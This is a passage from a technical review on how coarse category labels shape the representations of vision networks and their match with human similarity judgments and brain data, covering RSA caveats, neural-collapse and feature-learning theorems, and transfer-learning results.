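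So training on the wrong coarse classes can be worse than no training at all. In Ahn and colleagues' control, random classes sometimes worked as well as real superordinate ones, but those networks went on to learn basic-level names, whereas the pixel networks received no further training signal.

The eight classes made by hand, from the three questions about naturalness, size and setting, did much better. A language model drafted the answers for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, with "small" defined as small enough to hold in one hand, and Mehta and Bonner then corrected them. Networks trained on these classes did slightly worse than those trained on eight classes from CLIP, which beat networks trained on the 1,000 categories by almost 0.2 on the similarity judgments. So most of that lead apparently doesn't depend on a source model.

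The WordNet control gave a different result, since its networks needed at least ten classes to take the lead on similarity judgments. Eight CLIP classes were enough, but four WordNet classes were not, possibly because WordNet divides things very unevenly near the top. Its first division separates physical entities from abstractions, and almost everything in a photograph is a physical entity. This two-class label probably gives a network almost no information, while each of CLIP's median cuts provides a full bit.

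The controls show that the number of classes alone is a poor predictor of how human-like a network becomes. Training on two, four or eight classes can make a network very human-like, only moderately so, or less human-like than one with random weights, depending on where the boundaries between classes fall.

Another control replaces RSA with an encoding model. RSA uses a layer's activity unchanged, so units that vary a lot have a large influence on the distances. The encoding model instead uses regression to find, for each voxel, the weighted sum of units that best predicts the voxel's response. Its score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new photographs. By this measure, in high-level visual cortex, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network and those trained on 32 matched it, but none of the coarse networks did better.

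This suggests that both kinds of network contain about the same information useful for predicting the brain. Coarse training seems to change how much of the layer's variation each distinction accounts for. Mehta and Bonner fitted encoding models only to the fMRI data, so it remains open whether the much larger lead on similarity judgments would remain after a similar reweighting.

### Knowledge inherited from the source model

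Networks already trained on fine feedback, such as CLIP's captions or AlexNet's 1,000 categories, defined most of the successful classes. A sceptic can therefore argue that the experiment has not replaced fine feedback with coarse feedback, because a network trained on these classes learns a summary of what the earlier network learned.

Mehta and Bonner reply in part that the choice of source model matters little. DINOv3 is the most important case, because it learned from images without category names or captions. Networks trained on classes derived from it also had a significant lead in matching human judgments when there were eight or more classes. The distinctions between classes therefore need not come from human naming, although DINOv3's own training signal was very fine-grained.

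The coarse networks also matched people better than the source models did, so simply copying the source models' similarities can't explain the match. But the labels keep only the few broadest differences in the source models and discard hundreds of others. If people judge mostly by those broad differences, discarding the rest could explain the improvement.

Mehta and Bonner reduced the activity of a 1,000-class network and a coarse network to their first few principal components. The coarse network scored higher from three components onward. If it had merely learned a compressed version of the 1,000-class network's representation, the two should have scored alike when only a few components remained. Coarse training had produced a different arrangement of the objects, which trimming the 1,000-class network did not recover.

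There seems to be no published replication or rebuttal of these experiments. The closest later work, *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* by Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), also derives its training tasks from CLIP. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activity as a large set of mostly inactive units, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as small animals or things made of fabric. For each unit, the task was to predict which images activate it, given a few examples with feedback. They trained a model on thousands of these tasks on top of four frozen image networks, and it learned a linear transformation of their output.

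The transformed output predicted the THINGS choices better than the original output for all four networks. One of the four was a CLIP model, so tasks taken from CLIP brought a CLIP model's own representation closer to people's. This makes it more plausible that a student could also match people better than its source does. Tasks based on concepts from a late layer of CLIP worked better than tasks based on textures and object parts from a middle layer, much as classes based on content worked better than classes based on pixels.

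But when Demircan and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks without requiring it to work out each new task from examples, it usually matched people less closely. Their gains therefore depended on how the model was trained as well as on what it was trained on. They also trained on thousands of distinctions, so the study supports the usefulness of a source model more than it supports the claim that a few classes are enough.

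The handmade classes did not come from a trained model, but they still relied on human knowledge, because people chose naturalness, size and setting as the distinctions to use. All the successful labels in these experiments came from a system that already organised the visual world in a useful way. Mehta and Bonner show that a very small signal can pass enough of that organisation on to a new network. Their design cannot show whether a learner would come across such a signal without help.

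### Whether the score mainly rewards broad groups

A more serious objection is that RSA may favor networks trained on broad classes. Such networks naturally keep broad groups apart, and in the earlier example with four objects, a layer that distinguished only the broad groups got a high RSA score.

Six objects, three animals and three vehicles, form 15 pairs, 6 within a group and 9 across groups. If people find every within-group pair more similar than any cross-group pair, and also see finer differences among the pairs of each kind, the within-group pairs take ranks 1 to 6 and the cross-group pairs ranks 7 to 15, from most to least similar. A model that distinguishes only the two groups produces just two distances, so its six within-group pairs share the average rank of 3.5 and its nine cross-group pairs share rank 11.

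Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of these ranks. The average rank is 8, so six of the model's ranks deviate from it by −4.5 and nine by 3. The squares of these deviations sum to 6 × 20.25 + 9 × 9 = 202.5. For the human ranks, the squares sum to 280. The products of each model deviation and the corresponding human one also sum to 202.5. A model that cannot tell a dog from a cat therefore has a correlation with the human ranks of 202.5/√(202.5 × 280), or about 0.85.

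A hypothetical model with the opposite strengths would rank the six within-group pairs in the same order as people do, and the nine cross-group pairs too. But it would miss the broad grouping by mixing the two kinds, with the within-group pairs at ranks 2, 4, 7, 9, 12 and 14. Its Spearman correlation would be 0.52.

| Model | Spearman | Spearman with ties broken at random | Kendall's τ_a |
|---|---|---|---|
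| Knows only the groups | 0.85 | 0.72 on average | 0.51 |
| Knows only the finer orderings | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The last column uses another rank correlation, Kendall's τ_a. For each of the 105 combinations of two object pairs, it checks whether the model and people agree on which pair is more similar. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by 105. The groups-only model has 54 agreements and no disagreements, because the other combinations are ties, and scores about 0.51. The other model has 78 agreements and 27 disagreements, and scores about 0.49.

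Mehta and Bonner used the standard Spearman correlation. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend Kendall's τ_a whenever some of the models compared predict ties, because Spearman's correlation can favour a simplified model over the true one. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, whose framework Mehta and Bonner follow for choosing layers and estimating uncertainty, also recommends τ_a or random tie-breaking over the standard Spearman correlation.

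This choice probably did little harm in itself, because distances in a real network almost never tie exactly, and Nili and colleagues consider Spearman's correlation a good alternative when no model predicts ties. But the objection applies even without ties. A network that separated the groups and ordered the pairs of each kind at random would have no ties and would still score 0.72 on average in the example.

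THINGS adds to the effect because it contains few animals and plants. Pairs of them make up only 1.2% of all pairs, so a network could scramble every similarity among them and its overall score would hardly change.

Mehta and Bonner's best reply is the finding that 82% of objects improved, which shows that the advantage is spread widely over objects but does not answer this objection. Each object's score still depends on its distances to all the others, and for a gorilla, 89% of those are distances to things that are not alive. If a network moves the gorilla closer to animals in general and further from tools and furniture, the gorilla's score can rise even if the network confuses gorillas with lemurs.

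The reduction to a few principal components doesn't help much here either. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), neuroscientist Patrick Mineault discusses a study by Chen and Bonner that found a small set of dimensions common to brains and networks. He argues that combining principal components with RSA mostly registers the directions in which activity varies a lot, and barely registers the many directions in which it varies a little. Fine distinctions may well lie in those low-variance directions, in which case two networks could arrange animals very differently without this test detecting it.

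On the other hand, it may be appropriate for a measure to emphasise broad groups. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, studied 16 people who had arranged pictures of 92 objects on a screen by similarity. The instructions did not mention categories, yet 15 of the 16 reported sorting the pictures by category. Within a category, most of them used shape and colour.

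Jozwik and colleagues then predicted these judgments from labels that other people had given the pictures, such as *animal*, *face* or *great dane*. The category labels predicted the judgments better than any layer of AlexNet or VGG-16, two networks trained on 1,000 classes. The comparison used τ_a, so the tendency of Spearman's correlation to favor models that predict ties cannot explain the result. Networks trained on ImageNet's fine categories seem to give categories less weight than people do, and coarse training may correct this. However, the labels covered all levels from subordinate to superordinate, so the study does not show that broad classes alone would have been enough.

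The THINGS data contain information that RSA misses. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) share the concern that RSA gives similar scores to models with and without fine detail. They removed the object names from the human and network tables of dissimilarities and had an algorithm match the two sets of objects using only the distances. The algorithm should match the network's gorilla to the human gorilla if the network arranges animals as people do, but if the network has only the broad groups right, the match could be any animal.

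The results showed a difference between ImageNet classifiers and contrastive networks, which both had RSA scores of around 0.4. Some of the classifiers placed about 10% of the 1,854 objects correctly, while the contrastive networks did no better than chance. Takahashi and colleagues did not include networks trained on only a few classes. Applying their method to Mehta and Bonner's eight-class network would show whether its high score reflects detailed agreement with people or only well-separated groups.

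Some agreement on broad structure is also easier to get than agreement on detail, even between systems that have little in common. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) compared vision models with language models at several scales, using the same number of points each time. The centres of large clusters matched better across the two kinds of model than points within a cluster.

Other data sets test fine and broad judgments separately. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) scores vision models on both fine judgments, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, and broad ones, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. One of its sources, the Levels data set, contains odd-one-out questions in which the three images come from one, two or three categories.

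Demircan and colleagues also used Levels. Their transformation improved the match with people on questions within a single category for three of the four image networks, and made no clear difference for CLIP. So training on tasks about broad concepts can bring a network closer to people even on distinctions inside a category. But their image networks had already learned fine detail, which the transformation only had to rearrange. Mehta and Bonner's networks started from random weights and received at most six bits of feedback per photograph. The published comparisons do not separately test how well these networks match people within a class. Mehta and Bonner write that recognising many specific categories clearly takes more learning than a few broad distinctions can provide.

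## What coarse labels force a network to learn and what they leave to the data

A network trained only to recognise animals can get every answer right without distinguishing a gorilla from a lemur. Whether it distinguishes them anyway depends on the images, the network's design and the course of training. Theorists have studied this in networks simple enough for proofs, and two of their theorems seem to contradict each other. According to one, a network separates groups of inputs even when they share a label, but according to the other, it learns almost nothing about the features that distinguish such groups.

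### Neural collapse

Engineers usually continue training a classifier after it labels all its training images correctly, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's probability approaches 1. During this phase, the last layer before the output undergoes what Papyan, Han and Donoho called neural collapse in 2020. The activity patterns for all training images with the same label converge on their class mean. The class means spread out until every pair is equally far apart, and the output weights for each class line up with its mean.

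For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from their common centre, is −1/(K − 1). With two classes, the means therefore lie in opposite directions. With eight classes, they are about 98 degrees apart, and with 1,000, almost exactly 90.

If collapse were complete, this layer would encode only the labels. In an eight-class network, the distance between two photographs would be zero if they shared a class and one fixed value if they didn't. In a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a Dalmatian would be as far from a poodle as from a fire engine. Only the network trained on broad labels would then group the animals together, which would give it an advantage in comparisons with people.

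Most mathematical accounts of collapse use a model in which each image's activity pattern can take whatever value minimises the loss, whereas a real network has to compute the pattern from the pixels. The result in the model therefore depends only on the labels, not on the images. Real networks only approach collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that standard training does not enforce it, and researchers disagree about whether it extends from training images to new ones.

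The usual measure of collapse compares the variation within classes with the variation between them. A value near zero means little variation remains within a class, but what remains may still have structure. Suppose two coarse classes have their means at −1 and +1 on some unit. In the class at +1, the dogs average 1.01 and the airplanes 0.99, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. The variance within the class is then about a ten-thousandth of the variance between classes, so the class looks collapsed, but a threshold at 1.00 still separates dogs from airplanes almost perfectly.

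### Ten classes recovered from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu looked for such hidden structure in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023). They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs without regard to meaning: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on the five merged labels until the standard measures showed collapse.

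Each of the five merged classes still contained two clusters in the last layer, one for each original class. To measure how well these clusters matched the original classes, Yang and colleagues reduced the activity patterns to two dimensions and used an algorithm to split each merged class in two. They then trained a linear probe on the ten resulting groups. It classified over 93% of new photographs into the correct original class, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels. Perfect classification of the five merged classes with random choices within each pair would give 50%. However, the procedure relied on knowing that each merged class had two parts.

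The images shaped the layer before the labels did. Yang and colleagues tracked the average distance between each pair of original classes during training. Images from the same original class drew together first, and classes merged under one label, such as airplanes and dogs, did so later, when the network already labelled its training images perfectly. Even after 1,000 passes through the data, an airplane's pattern was closer to those of other airplanes than to those of dogs.

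They also did the reverse, splitting each class at random into two and training on the resulting 20 labels. Early in training, the network formed ten clusters, and this ten-class structure was fainter but still visible at the end.

Natural classes gave a weaker result. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories in 20 official superclasses of five each, such as aquatic mammals. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses, it separated only some of the categories inside them. It mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but it separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the 20 groups were random instead, the network separated the categories inside them much better. Yang and colleagues judged the separation by eye, from two-dimensional maps of a few superclasses, so this result is less precise than the 93%.

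Whether a network preserves the fine structure in the images also depends on its design. DenseNet, another convolutional network, showed the hidden structure on the merged CIFAR-10 classes, but an older design called VGG did not. The strength of the effect varied with settings such as the learning rate.

### A theorem for four clusters

Yang and colleagues proved a version of their result for a much simpler case. The inputs come from four clusters whose centres are all at distance τ from the origin and at right angles to one another. Each input is its cluster's centre plus random noise. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have −1. The network has one hidden layer, and training changes only the weights leading into it.

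According to the theorem, after a suitable number of training steps, two inputs from cluster 1 will with high probability produce hidden patterns that are far closer to each other than to the pattern of any input from cluster 2. The network therefore separates the clusters even though they have the same label.

The two clusters can come to activate the hidden neurons differently because training magnifies small random differences in how strongly a neuron responds to each cluster. Let ζ₁ and ζ₂ be a neuron's responses to the centres of clusters 1 and 2 before the activation function. Near zero, the activation function in the proof is z³/3, whose slope is z². If we ignore the noise, a training step of size η raises ζ₁ by (ητ²/8)ζ₁² and ζ₂ by (ητ²/8)ζ₂². Because the centres are at right angles, neither response affects the other's growth. If a neuron's random starting weights make ζ₁ twice as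 large as ζ₂, then ζ₁ grows four times as much as ζ₂ in the first step.

The proof applies under narrow conditions. In Yang and colleagues' example, a network with log d neurons trains on d^0.32 examples of d dimensions each. For a million dimensions, that is about 14 neurons and 83 examples. The proof also covers only a stage of training in which the neurons still operate in the near-zero part of the activation function. It shows that separation without labels is possible, and it agrees with the finding that the structure of the images appears early, but it gives little indication of how much of that structure a large network retains at the end of training.

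### Common features and rare ones

The opposing theorem comes from *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* by Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024). In their mathematical model, an image is a set of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to the whole superclass, such as the shape of a cat's ears. About as many contain a feature of one subclass, such as the fur of a particular breed, and the rest are noise. The features are equally strong and at right angles to one another.

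An easy image contains both the common feature of its superclass and the feature of its subclass. In a hard image, such as a close-up of fur, noise replaces the common feature. The hard image also has faint traces of the other superclass's common feature and one patch of strong noise, so a network has to recognise the subclass feature to classify it reliably.

Hong and colleagues mathematically analyzed a two-layer network trained only on easy images. With two coarse labels, the network's error on new easy images approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, but its error on hard images stays above a fixed level for any practical training time. With subclass labels, its error approaches zero on both kinds of image, even though it is still tested only on telling the two superclasses apart.

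The proof follows the neurons that happen to respond to each feature at the start of training. If a superclass has k subclasses, its common feature appears in every one of its training images, while each subclass feature appears in about one in k. With coarse labels, the response to the common feature therefore grows about k times as fast as the response to a subclass feature. Once it is strong enough to give the right answer, the loss is close to zero and training changes little else. The common-feature response becomes proportional to log d, where d is the dimension of a patch, while the subclass response is at most about (log d)/k. With 100 subclasses, the subclass response would be at most about a hundredth as strong.

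With fine labels, the network has a separate output for each subclass. Within a subclass, the two kinds of feature are equally frequent, so their detectors grow at similar speeds.

*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical test on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 12.7 million training photographs and 21,843 labels. Hong and colleagues trained a vision transformer on either these labels or broader ones from WordNet, then trained it further on one of two target tasks. One task was to sort photographs into ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, for which the paper reports exact scores. The other was to decide whether a photograph shows a living thing.

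| Classes in the first stage | Accuracy on 1,000 categories | Error on "living thing" |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% | 6.56% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% | 6.76% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% | 6.70% |
| 519 | 77.53% | 6.97% |
| 160 | 75.53% | 7.31% |
| 38 | 72.75% | 7.55% |
| 2 (living or not) | not tested | 7.90% |

A transformer trained only on the smaller ImageNet reaches 77.91% on its 1,000 categories. Training first on 38 broad classes gave a lower score, despite using about ten times as many photographs. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it concerns targets coarser than the training labels, and the 1,000 categories are finer than the 38 classes.

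The results for the question about living things fit the theorem better. Training first on the finest labels removed about a sixth of the errors, even though the final task had only two answers. One would expect a modest gain if fine labels help mainly with rare, difficult images. However, Hong and colleagues trained only one network per condition on this collection, so small differences in the table, such as 6.70% versus 6.76%, mean little.

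Coarsely trained networks can still match human similarity judgments better, since those depend on distances and not on accuracy.

Fine labels also have to divide the images sensibly to help. In another experiment, Hong and colleagues trained networks to sort half a million nature photographs from iNaturalist into 11 broad groups of organisms. A network trained twice on the 11 groups had an error of 5.25%. Training first on 1,103 biological classes lowered the error to 4.79%, while splitting the groups at random raised it to at least 6.10%. Dividing each group by clustering CLIP's activity patterns made little difference, with errors of 5.14% to 5.37%. Hong and colleagues report that too many biological classes also do harm, but the evidence is thin, since the error with 6,485 classes was 4.84%, only slightly higher than with 1,103.

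### Why both theorems can hold

The theorems make different assumptions about what inputs with the same label have in common. In the four-cluster case, they have nothing in common. A neuron that detects only cluster 1 doesn't help with cluster 2, so the network has to learn about both. In the patch model, every training image contains a common feature that is enough to determine the label, so the subclass features are unnecessary, and they are also rare.

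A network trained on coarse labels learns to distinguish the members of a class mainly when they look different. It is more likely to separate airplanes from dogs that share a label than to separate one breed of dog from another. This fits what Yang and colleagues saw in CIFAR-100, where networks separated the members of random groups much better than the members of the official superclasses.

The same idea may explain why Ahn and colleagues' networks trained on superordinate labels did about as well as those trained on basic-level labels, even on odd-one-out questions within a single superordinate class. Members of a class such as *furniture* share few attributes, so a network may have to learn chairs, tables and lamps separately, whereas it can recognise dogs by features that most breeds share. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

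The theorems also use different criteria for success. Yang and colleagues compare distances with one another, so a small but regular separation between clusters counts as success. Hong and colleagues ask whether the response to a subclass feature is strong enough to overcome distracting noise. A response a hundred times weaker than the main one may fail that test but still be readable with a probe. Such faint distinctions would hardly affect a network's RSA score, though encoding models like Mehta and Bonner's could still use them.

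Hong and colleagues assume that the training set contains no hard images, and this assumption favours their conclusion more than any other. If some dogs appeared only as close-ups of fur, a network would have to use the fur to label them *dog*. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they exaggerate the effect on purpose, but suggest that a real network with a few hard images might still memorise flaws in its training data before it learned the rarer features.

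### When finer labels get in the way

Fine labels do not always help when the final task is coarse. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio et al., 2026) explains why by splitting the fine-label loss into the coarse-label loss and the loss from uncertainty among fine labels within the coarse class. Suppose a network shown a dog gives probabilities of 0.6 to *dog*, 0.2 to *cat* and 0.1 each to *car* and *truck*. Its fine-label loss is −log₂ 0.6, or 0.74 bits. The probability of *animal* is 0.8, so its coarse-label loss is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits. The remaining 0.42 bits come from uncertainty between dog and cat, since the probability of *dog* given *animal* is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

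Fine training always minimises the sum of these two parts. The second part can help the network learn better features, or it can use up limited capacity on distinctions that the coarse task does not need. The outcome depends partly on what Pirovano and colleagues call boundary redundancy, which is high when fine labels require many boundaries that are irrelevant to the coarse task.

A network can separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks without learning to tell cats from dogs. It has to learn that distinction if the coarse classes are instead *cat or truck* and *dog or car*. Pirovano and colleagues trained small networks, with 30 hidden neurons, on groupings of both kinds. Fine labels consistently improved accuracy on the coarse task with the mixed grouping, but never with the natural one. They helped with an intermediate grouping only when there was little training data.

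Experiments with eight classes from each of four image collections showed a similar dependence on data and capacity. Fine labels tended to help when the network had many weights relative to the number of training examples. Coarse labels did better when data was plentiful and the network was small, because the network then fit the fine classes poorly.

Boundary redundancy is hard to measure in photographs, and Pirovano and colleagues found no definition that works for all data, so they built an artificial task in which they could control it. Points lie on concentric circles that alternate between two coarse classes. If each circle has its own fine label, fine and coarse labels require the same boundaries and the redundancy is zero. If 30% of the points on every circle carry the fine label of another circle in the same coarse class, the redundancy is 0.3. With zero redundancy, fine training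 was never worse than coarse training, and it was better when data was scarce. As redundancy rose, the accuracy of fine training fell.

Coarse labels reveal least about the members of natural superclasses, which have high redundancy. Pirovano and colleagues found that fine labels often don't help with the coarse task for such superclasses, but Hong and colleagues found that they did help with the natural division into living and non-living things. Network size may explain the difference. A large transformer can learn thousands of extra distinctions without losing accuracy on the main one, whereas 30 neurons may be too few. However, size doesn't give a simple rule. Low redundancy again favoured fine labels in convolutional networks, but AlexNet, the largest network in the study, showed a further reversal at very high ratios of weights to data, which Pirovano and colleagues don't explain.

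### How much detail survives in larger collections

Engineers often train a network on one task and reuse its features for another. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros trained AlexNet on either ImageNet's 1,000 categories or 127 broader classes from WordNet. They then trained each network further to find objects in photographs or to classify scenes. On objects, the 127-class network scored 55.5 and the 1,000-category network scored 58.3. On scenes, they scored 48.7% and 52.2%. Networks without previous training scored 41.3 on objects and 35.7% on scenes, so the broader labels gave about four fifths of the improvement that the 1,000 categories did.

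Huh and colleagues also tested whether the 127-class network could distinguish categories that its labels had merged. They assigned each photograph the category of the photograph with the most similar activity pattern in the network. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 categories.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) later extended the comparison from accuracy to robustness in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They trained networks on ImageNet with 5 to 1,000 classes, then on photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, and measured how well the networks handled photographs from cameras at new locations. Using all 1,000 classes worked best, and using 232 was only slightly worse. Even five classes gave significantly more robustness than no ImageNet training. The number of photographs mattered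 more than the number of classes.

*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2020) combines coarse labels with contrastive training, which teaches a network to distinguish individual images. The intended use is visual search, where a customer who submits a photograph of a husky wants pictures of huskies and not just dogs. The researchers trained with 11 coarse ImageNet classes and tested how often a photograph and its closest match shared one of the 1,000 original categories. They did so 42.8% of the time with contrastive training alone, 21.1% with coarse labels alone, 51.4% with both, and 66.4% with training on all 1,000 categories.

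The two signals partly offset each other's weaknesses. Training a network to tell every image apart makes it sensitive to backgrounds and other details unrelated to the category. Coarse labels counteract some of that by drawing related images together, but on their own they do too little to separate huskies from poodles. *Grafit* (Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2020) obtained a similar improvement using the 127 classes from Huh and colleagues and an additional loss that rewarded a network for giving altered copies of one photograph similar activity patterns.

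A system that always identifies the coarse class but guesses at random among its fine classes provides a baseline. If all fine classes are equally common, its accuracy is the number of coarse classes divided by the number of fine ones. Any accuracy above that reflects distinctions the labels did not require.

| Study | Coarse → fine classes | Guessing within the coarse class | Coarse labels only | Coarse labels plus image-level signal |
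|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, arbitrary pairs | 5 → 10 | 50% | over 93% | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20 → 100 | 20% | 37.1% | 57.0% |
| Touvron and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20 → 100 | 20% | 71.8% | 77.7% |
| Touvron and colleagues, ImageNet | 127 → 1,000 | 12.7% | 54.7% | 69.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, ImageNet | 11 → 1,000 | 1.1% | 21.1% | 51.4% |

Every coarsely trained network, including those with natural classes, did much better than guessing. So the patch model's prediction that subclass features almost vanish is too pessimistic for real photographs, at least for distinguishing ordinary images. But coarse labels still leave much of the available detail unlearned, as the gains from the image-level signal show.

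The two CIFAR-100 rows use the same 20 coarse labels, but the scores for training on those labels alone are 37.1% and 71.8%. Xu and colleagues used ResNet-18 and classified each image by the single image most similar to it, while Touvron and colleagues used the larger ResNet-50, a different training recipe and a vote among several similar images. The table therefore can't show exactly how much detail remains after training with a given number of labels, and each percentage should be read alongside the training method.

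### Recovering the factors behind the data

Under certain conditions, classification can even recover the factors that generate the images, such as an object's size, colour and position, as Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. The network's activity then equals the true factors up to a linear transformation, so a probe can read each factor from it.

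In their model, the factors of an image form a point z on a sphere. Each class c has a centre v on the sphere, and the points for its images scatter around v with a density proportional to exp(κv·z), where κ sets how tightly they cluster. Different factors must always produce different images. There must also be enough classes, with centres spread in enough directions, and training must reach the lowest possible loss.

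The main step of the argument is short if the classes are equally common. For an image with factors z, the log ratio of the true probabilities of classes a and b is then κ(v_a − v_b)·z. The network's log ratio is the dot product of its activity pattern and the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. At the lowest possible loss, the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so the two log ratios must be equal for every pair of classes. If the differences between class centres span the space of factors, the activity pattern must be a linear function of z.

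Very coarse labels have trouble meeting the theorem's condition on the number of classes. K classes provide only K − 1 independent differences, so eight classes can determine at most seven factors, and photographs surely vary in more ways than that. A network trained on eight classes may represent further factors, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

Once there are as many classes as the theory requires, their breadth matters less. The guarantee also holds when every image has its own label, as long as the images come from suitable underlying classes. Reizinger and colleagues confirmed the theory on simulated data and found that networks trained on ImageNet contain linearly readable stand-ins for such factors. But real training may not reach the ideal solution. In the iNaturalist experiment of Hong and colleagues, starting with one label per photograph gave an average error of 6.54%,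 worse than using the 11 groups throughout.

The theorem and neural collapse, in which all differences within a class disappear, apply under different conditions. The theorem assumes that classes overlap, so an image near a boundary could belong to either class. The best output for such an image is a graded probability, and these gradations contain the information about the factors. In an ordinary training set, each photograph has one definite label. A network that keeps training after it has learned all the labels pushes the probability of each photograph's label towards 1 and loses the gradations. How much information about the factors survives may therefore depend on when training stops.

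Training on several coarse tasks can have a similar effect to training on many classes. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that learning multiple tasks leads simple feedforward networks to develop what they call abstract representations. In these, a distinction such as large versus small corresponds to roughly the same direction whatever the object's other properties. The networks could then learn new tasks from a few examples. Abstract representations emerged with both supervised and reinforcement learning.

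Mehta and Bonner trained their network on one task rather than several, combining the answers to three yes-no questions into a single label. With a separate output for each question, the eight combinations of answers could form the corners of a cube, where objects with two answers in common are closer than objects with none. A single eight-way label instead favours eight equally distant points, so a small natural outdoor object is as far from a large natural outdoor one as from a large manufactured indoor one. Training the same network both ways would show how much the form of a coarse signal matters when the information in it stays the same.

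## Supervised, self-supervised and language-supervised vision models compared

The experiments described so far mostly trained new networks and varied their labels. Researchers have also compared many existing networks with people or brains. These comparisons cover a much wider range of training signals, including some that use no labels, but the networks also differ in their training images, size and settings.

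### Contrastive and image-text training

SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. Given one copy, the network has to pick out the other from a batch that also contains copies of many other photographs. The loss is

−log₂ [exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)]

where s is the similarity between the activity patterns of two copies, s₊ is its value for the correct pair, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The constant τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the result. This is cross-entropy loss with every photograph as its own class, so no category label can be finer.

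Suppose a copy of a dog photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, 0.5 to a photograph of another dog and 0.1 to a truck. With τ = 0.1, the network gives the partner a probability of 98%, and the loss is 0.03 bits. The loss pushes each wrong candidate away in proportion to its probability, so it pushes the other dog away about 55 (e⁴) times as strongly as the truck. Contrastive training therefore pushes hardest on images that the network already represents as similar, many of which people would group together.

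The alterations act as a second training signal because they determine which differences the network learns to ignore. To recognise a photograph after cropping and recolouring, a network must rely on features that survive these changes, and photographs of similar things may share many such features. However, *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* describes a control in which an AlexNet learned category labels with the same alterations as a contrastive AlexNet. The alterations did not improve the label-trained network's match with mouse visual cortex, which suggests that the contrastive network matched better because of the contrastive loss.

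Other self-supervised methods use different targets. Barlow Twins trains the network to represent copies of the same photograph similarly, without contrasting them with other photographs. A masked autoencoder fills in missing patches of an image. An older method, RotNet, rotates a photograph by one of four angles and trains the network to predict which, so its training signal carries only two bits per photograph.

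CLIP trains an image network and a text network together to give matching images and captions in a batch similar representations and mismatched ones dissimilar representations. Most images have their own caption, so the signal is nearly as fine-grained as in image-only contrastive training. But one caption may mention a Dalmatian, another a dog and a third some farm animals, depending on what the writer chose to mention. Image-text training therefore mixes subordinate, basic and superordinate names, and adds settings and activities that category labels leave out.

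### Odd-one-out choices

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared nearly 80 networks with human choices from THINGS. For each triple of images, they found the two with the most similar activity patterns in the network and counted the third as its choice of odd one out. Guessing would match the human choice 33% of the time, and the most any network could achieve is about 67%.

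Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately were hardly more human-like, with a correlation of only 0.10 between accuracy and agreement with people. Larger networks weren't more human-like either, and design made little difference. A version of MobileNet-V2, a small network, agreed with people on 50.7% of triples. The much larger NASNet-L, trained with the same loss, agreed on 51.7%, although it was 6 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet.

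The loss function mattered more. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared copies of ResNet-50 that had learned the same 1,000 categories equally well with different versions of the loss. The network trained with label smoothing, which reserves a little probability for every wrong class, agreed with people on 45.8% of triples. Agreement was 52.8% for a network trained with a loss that compares activity patterns with class weights only by the angle between them. The labels were equally fine-grained for both networks, so an effect of the training objective is not necessarily an effect of granularity.

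Several self-supervised networks in the study also used ResNet-50 and ImageNet's photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored each network before and after a linear transformation, which multiplies every activity pattern by a matrix W. They fitted W to predict human choices, then tested it on other objects.

| Training signal for ResNet-50 | Agreement with people | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
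| 1,000 ImageNet categories | 51.0% | 56.1% |
| Contrastive (SimCLR) | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| Contrastive (MoCo-v2) | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| Matching copies only (Barlow Twins) | 42.4% | 50.5% |
| Which of four rotations (RotNet) | 39.8% | 50.8% |

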